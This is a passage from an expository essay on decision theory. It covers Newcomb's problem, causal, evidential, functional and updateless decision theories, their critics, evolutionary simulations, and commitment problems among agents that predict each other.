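The larger difficulty is whether reason can produce such a change. If the farmer needs a hypnotist, she is not much better off than the man who took the drug. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person would need no outside help, because her desires would change automatically whenever the change served them. He compares this to the way people come to want something when they see that it would achieve their ends. But a desire for a means usually goes away once the end is achieved. If the early farmer wanted to return help only as a means of getting it, she would stop wanting to when her neighbour went home. MacIntosh's argument requires her to keep wanting to return help for its own sake, and it is much less obvious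 that reason alone could produce that desire.

The proposal also applies to deterrence. MacIntosh imagines a leader who wants above all to minimize harm to everyone, including the enemy. To prevent an attack, she has to become someone who wants to retaliate if it comes. He says she need not become a complete monster, since she still wants to avoid every harm except those she had to threaten. An editor of the journal that published his paper objected that such a person's life would be going horribly by any proper measure. MacIntosh replied that no fixed measure could coherently guide an agent through a case like this. If deterrence failed, she would act on her new desire and bring about the outcome she had once ranked last.

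## Which decision theory suits an agent whose choices others predict?

MacIntosh's farmer returns help because she has come to want to. Some decision theorists would leave her preferences unchanged and revise how she compares her acts. Their main test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes: a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. The agent knows all this, but not which prediction he made.

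Nozick saw a good argument on each side. People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. But the $1 million is either already in its box or not, and either way taking both boxes brings $1,000 more.

### Two ways to work out expected utility

Each argument corresponds to a theory of how to calculate expected utility. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should weight each outcome *o* by its probability given that she performs the act *a*:

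EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*)

If dollars measure utility, this favours taking one box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there:

One box: 0.99(1,000,000) + 0.01(0) = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.99(1,000) + 0.01(1,001,000) = 11,000

According to causal decision theory, she should count only what the act would bring about:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) U(*o*)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that she imagines performing the act, changes whatever the act would cause, and holds everything else fixed, including the contents of the opaque box. If the million is there with probability *m*, the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000*m* to her and both boxes are worth 1,000,000*m* + 1,000, so she takes both whatever *m* is. The predictor usually foresees this, so causal decision theorists average only $11,000.

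Sobel's maximizers are causal decision theorists. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, when Sobel evaluated an act, he counted a result only if the act would cause it, or if it was already true and would remain true if the agent performed the act. This is why Sobel denied that a parallel between two players' decisions lets either player influence the other.

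The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same issue when the players are replicas who reason alike. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this case is a Newcomb problem, in which the replica's cooperation corresponds to the million and the gain from defecting corresponds to the $1,000. Suppose the replicas act alike with probability *r*. With the farmers' payoffs, an evidential decision theorist values cooperating at 2*r* and defecting at 1*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*, so she cooperates if *r* is above three-quarters. A causal decision theorist defects even if *r* is 1.

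Evidential decision theory gives poor advice in a case from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). An honest predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. She also predicts whether the owner would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. After the letter arrives, paying proves that the house is sound, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But the payment has no effect on whether there are termites. If one house in ten has them, owners who would pay lose $100,900 on average and owners who would refuse lose $100,000.

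### The traveller in the desert

Neither theory helps the traveller in a case of Parfit's. She is stranded in the desert, and being left there would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take her to town if he thinks she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he predicts with 99 per cent accuracy whether she will.

Once she is in town, paying can't bring about her rescue, so a causal decision theorist refuses. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, because she already knows that the driver rescued her and paying would tell her nothing new about it. The driver usually foresees this and leaves them both behind. On average, the two ways of behaving in town are worth:

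Paying: 0.99(−1,000) + 0.01(−1,000,000) = −10,990

Refusing: 0.99(−1,000,000) + 0.01(0) = −990,000

A causal decision theorist can do this calculation in the desert. Binding herself before the driver decides would cause him to judge her differently, so she would pay up to $979,010 for an enforceable contract. If nobody can supply one, she is in the same position as the early farmer, who could get help if she could make herself return it.

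### How the functional rule works

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed functional decision theory, under which the traveller would pay without a contract. A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure. The same procedure may also run elsewhere, for example in a replica, and a good predictor may have a model of it.

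She starts with a picture of her situation that includes this procedure. She supposes that the procedure outputs a particular act, and changes everything that depends on the output: her own act, her replica's act, and any prediction that someone reached by modelling her reasoning. She leaves everything else as it was and works out the expected utility. After doing this for each act, she performs the one with the highest result. If *F*(*x*) is the output of her procedure when she has information *x*, the rule is to maximize:

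EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)) U(*o*)

In Newcomb's problem, she compares 990,000 with 11,000 and takes one box. She cooperates with a perfect replica, because her procedure gets her 2 if it outputs cooperation and 1 if it outputs defection. But she doesn't pay when she gets the letter about termites, because whether there are termites doesn't depend on her reasoning. In town, the traveller pays, because if her procedure output refusal, the driver would probably have foreseen it and left her in the desert.

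Gauthier had made much the same calculation about dispositions. A functional decision theorist can use it when she is already deciding whether to help in her neighbour's field, without first acquiring a disposition and then asking whether acting on it is rational. She helps if her neighbour judges people correctly more than two-thirds of the time. For the same reason, she drinks Kavka's toxin if the scanner works by modelling her reasoning.

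In return, a functional decision theorist must sometimes pass up money she can see. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. A functional decision theorist who sees the million still leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange, but point out that people who would take both boxes seldom see the million.

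### What depends on a decision procedure?

The rule requires an agent to suppose something impossible. A fixed procedure gives only one output for a given input, so supposing that it gives another is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of what would follow from such a supposition. They assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on her procedure, and they say that how to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from statements that may turn out to be false, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a sign that the problem isn't hopeless.

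Schwarz was less optimistic in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He noted that when mathematicians suppose something impossible, they usually do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. He wondered why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who performs the act, which is possible because there could be such people. He thought the theory already closely resembled *Morals by Agreement*, and this change would bring it closer.

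The answer also depends on how the predictor works. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagined a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist should apparently treat her prediction as fixed and take both boxes. MacAskill thought that most predictors would be more like this one, and that the theory therefore fails to recommend taking one box in most Newcomb problems. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also observes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume a method quite different from sorting people into categories.

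This is a serious limitation in Hume's valley. If the late farmer works out what his neighbour will conclude at harvest time, his prediction depends on her reasoning and she has a functional reason to help him. If he trusts her because she blushes easily or comes from an honest family, it is much less clear that she has such a reason. Gauthier's calculation is the same in both cases, because it only requires him to be right often enough.

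### Does the better theory win?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by arguing that people who follow it get more of what they want. They also argue that it would be strange to think another theory correct while hoping that one's daughter never adopts it.

Causal decision theorists have long replied that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. An environment can reward any way of choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, imagine a predictor who rewards people for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she doesn't care how anyone reaches a decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

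Schwarz pointed out that which choice does better depends on whom one compares. Of two people in front of identical boxes, the one who takes both leaves with $1,000 more. Among everyone who meets the predictor, those who take one box do far better, because they usually find the million in it. Both comparisons are correct, but an engineer building an agent should care about the second. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that the agent in front of the boxes should take both.

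MacAskill recommended using causal decision theory to judge dispositions and acts separately. On that view, the traveller should become someone who pays, but paying is the wrong act. This is close to Parfit's view and avoids impossible suppositions. But it gives the traveller no way to become someone who pays if she can't find a contract. Schwarz suggested designing agents with different preferences. An agent who cares enough about her replica cooperates with it, and one who is proud enough refuses a blackmailer, even though both are causal decision theorists.

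Causal decision theorists have a problem of their own when a predictor is out to get them. Suppose Death has perfectly predicted whether a woman will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. If she expects to stay, she thinks that Death will be in Damascus and wants to flee. If she expects to flee, she wants to stay. In Sobel's terms, her choice doesn't resolve. Let *s* be the probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying and fleeing are equally good when:

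1,000,000(1 − *s*) = 1,000,000*s* − 1,000

This gives *s* = 0.5005, and James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, would have her settle there. She then values each option as though it gave her about an even chance of living, although she knows that she will die wherever she goes. She would refuse to pay $1 for a coin whose toss even Death can't predict, though it would give her a real one-in-two chance of living. A functional decision theorist would buy the coin, and if no coin were offered, she would stay and save the $1,000. Schwarz replied that most causal decision theorists don't accept that their theory gets such cases wrong, but declining the coin is hard to defend.

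MacAskill's own example is at least as awkward for the functional theory. An agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see a bomb in Left, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying the agent would take Right. No one else is alive, so her choice won't affect anyone's later expectations.

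The agent should take Left under the functional rule, because if her procedure outputs Left, there is almost certainly no bomb and she saves $100. The rule would favour Right only if burning to death were worse for her than losing 10^26 dollars. MacAskill objected that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

Abram Demski defended taking Left by appealing to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation. She judges it by the probabilities she had before observing anything, and later follows it. Demski argued that a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it. Almost everyone with a policy of taking Left finds no bomb there and keeps $100, so by that measure taking Left is the better policy.

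MacAskill objected that an agent who ignores new evidence would choose an avocado sandwich even after learning that she prefers hummus. Demski replied that she can adopt the policy of eating whichever she turns out to like. That answers the sandwich objection, but in the bomb case Demski and MacAskill agree about all the probabilities and disagree about whether the agent should still be guided by the ones she held before she saw the bomb. Another reader pointed out that the case also depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the real agent can take Right when she sees a bomb without changing the prediction.

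### Are some problems unfair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory wins in "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in the problem at hand. They concede that no theory could win in every problem, since someone might punish people just for following it.

They couldn't make this definition precise. Suppose someone punishes anybody who does the same thing as a copy of a particular functional decision theorist. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet that theorist is always punished, while others may avoid it by acting differently. Schwarz added that the definition seems to assume the point in dispute. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control.

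Schwarz gave another test in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). In the case he called Newcomb's Revenge, the demon fills the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If this demon is also right 99 per cent of the time, people who would take one box in the original problem get $11,000 on average, and those who would take both get $991,000.

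Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by the definition because its payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. But someone deciding what kind of agent to be has to consider both demons. Being a one-boxer gains her $979,000 on average when she meets the original predictor and loses her $980,000 when she meets the vengeful one, so it pays only if slightly more than half of these meetings are with the original. A reader answered that people often reward trustworthiness, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems true of ordinary life, but it is a fact about the environment rather than about rationality.

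The restriction runs into more trouble when the other party chooses how to respond. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and can release a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she mistakenly expects a refuser to pay with probability *e*, a policy of refusing loses $1,000,000*e* on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000. A functional decision theorist therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat, if *e* is below one in a thousand. Schwarz thought it insane to accept ruin when one could escape it by paying $1. A functional decision theorist facing a $1 demand refuses only if *e* is below one in a million, but he was right that she would accept ruin if the blackmailer were that reliable.

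This example assumes that the blackmailer's rule is fixed. Suppose instead that she can resolve to threaten everyone, whatever she predicts. A victim who takes this policy as given will pay, because refusing no longer prevents the threat, and this makes the policy attractive to the blackmailer. But a victim who thinks the blackmailer adopted the policy only because she predicted that the victim would pay has a reason to refuse. Each would prefer that the other adapt.

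The problem looks fair because nobody rewards or punishes a theory, and the payoffs depend only on what the two parties do and expect each other to do. But the functional rule doesn't settle it until someone specifies whose policy depends on whose. Calling a problem fair only if the other party's policy is fixed in advance would exclude most of the interactions that Gauthier and Sobel were arguing about. It would also exclude interactions with people who judge an agent by how she treats others. The existence of such people is one reason no program can be best against every opponent.

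### Functional agents in a population

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the question of success by simulation. The 10,000 simulated agents were split equally among functional decision theorists, unconditional cooperators, and defectors, who stood in for causal decision theorists. They played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 10 for exploiting a cooperator, 7 for joint cooperation, 4 for joint defection and 1 for being exploited. Before each game, both players received a signal of the other's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. The functional decision theorists cooperated when the signal indicated another functional decision theorist and otherwise defected.

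In the first generation, a functional agent could expect to score 6.8 per game, a defector 6.1 and a cooperator 3.1. After every 100 rounds, Topper replaced about 1 per cent of the population in a way that favoured agents with high scores, and switched 0.1 per cent to a random type. The functional agents took over within 750 generations. They also took over, though more slowly, when the signal was right about 65 per cent of the time. When its accuracy was 60 per cent or below, they never cooperated, so they did no better than defectors.

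When Topper started with about nine defectors for every functional agent, the functional agents still won, but only because the random switching slowly made them more common. They began to cooperate when the two groups were about equal in size. Without the switching, the proportions did not change. Like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, functional agents need enough of their own kind before they can gain from cooperating.

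Topper also tested 3,000 agents on the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with $10,000 in place of the million and a predictor who was right 99 per cent of the time. The functional agents again took over. When he chose the sums and the predictor's accuracy at random, they quickly dominated in three runs out of six. In a third game, everyone guessed a number from 0 to 100 and tried to come closest to two-thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78 per cent functional and 22 per cent causal agents. Topper admitted that his causal agents were rather shallow, since they ignored one another when predicting the average.

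The Prisoner's Dilemma result supports conditional cooperation more than functional decision theory, because an agent that followed the same rule for any other reason would have scored the same. The population also contained nobody who could take advantage of the functional agents. A defector who sent the same signals could do so. In a population of functional agents, who average 6.7 each, such a defector would get 0.9(10) + 0.1(4) = 9.4. These mimics would spread until they made up about 44 per cent of the population. Cooperating would then no longer be worthwhile by the functional rule, and everyone would get 4.

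### When others choose policies too

Replicas are the easiest case for the functional theory. In Hi-Lo, two players who know that they follow the same procedure both choose High, because the procedure gets them 2 if it outputs High and 1 if it outputs Low. Gauthier's joint-decision argument led to the same conclusion. Sobel objected that such reasoning would also support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Functional decision theorists accept this, but only for players whose reasoning is linked, and two people can both be rational without following the same procedure.

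*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes learning agents for whom such a link can arise without anyone building it in. Each agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts, so it takes its own actions as evidence about how similar agents will act. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical such agents can converge on cooperation if they start out thinking it likely enough that they are identical. A preference for simple hypotheses encourages this belief, because the description of a world with two copies of one agent is roughly half as long as that of a world with two different agents of similar complexity.

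Most people who predict each other are not copies of each other. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who suggested that functional decision theory may be best understood as a way of writing down games that contain good predictors, which game theorists could then solve by their usual methods. This helps show what the theory contributes. Once the traveller's problem includes the driver's response to her policy, paying is plainly the better policy.

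But the usual methods often don't lead to a single answer. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), an agent whose opponents follow fixed rules faces a one-person problem, but games in which several agents choose typically have many equilibria. Letting the agents use richer policies, such as ones with longer memories, also changes which outcomes are equilibria. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), which studies policies written in ordinary language, argues that an agent can't find a good one just by maximizing her utility against others' current policies, because those who infer her policy will adjust their own. It proposes having language models revise each party's policy in turn as a reply to the rest.

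Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which agents choose policies instead of acts, but they set it aside because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only when there are several agents. Demski likewise claimed that updateless decision theory is optimal for one player and said that this doesn't cover games with more than one. Chicken shows what is missing. With the payoffs used earlier, Row's result depends as follows on how Column's choice is related to hers:

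| | Row yields | Row drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Column is Row's replica** | 2 | 0 |
| **Column predicts Row and responds** | 1 | 3 |
| **Column has committed to driving straight** | 1 | 0 |

Row should yield to a replica or to someone who has already committed, and drive straight at someone who will adapt to her. An updateless Row can choose this policy in advance and follow it without a bond. The traveller could do the same because the driver's way of responding was fixed before she chose.

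But Column may be choosing his policy by the same method, and he would like Row to adapt to him. If each expects the other to adapt, both drive straight and get 0. If each tries to commit to a policy first, they are in a commitment race. Choosing Row's best policy requires knowing how Column's policy depends on it, but in this game the two players are competing to determine that dependence.
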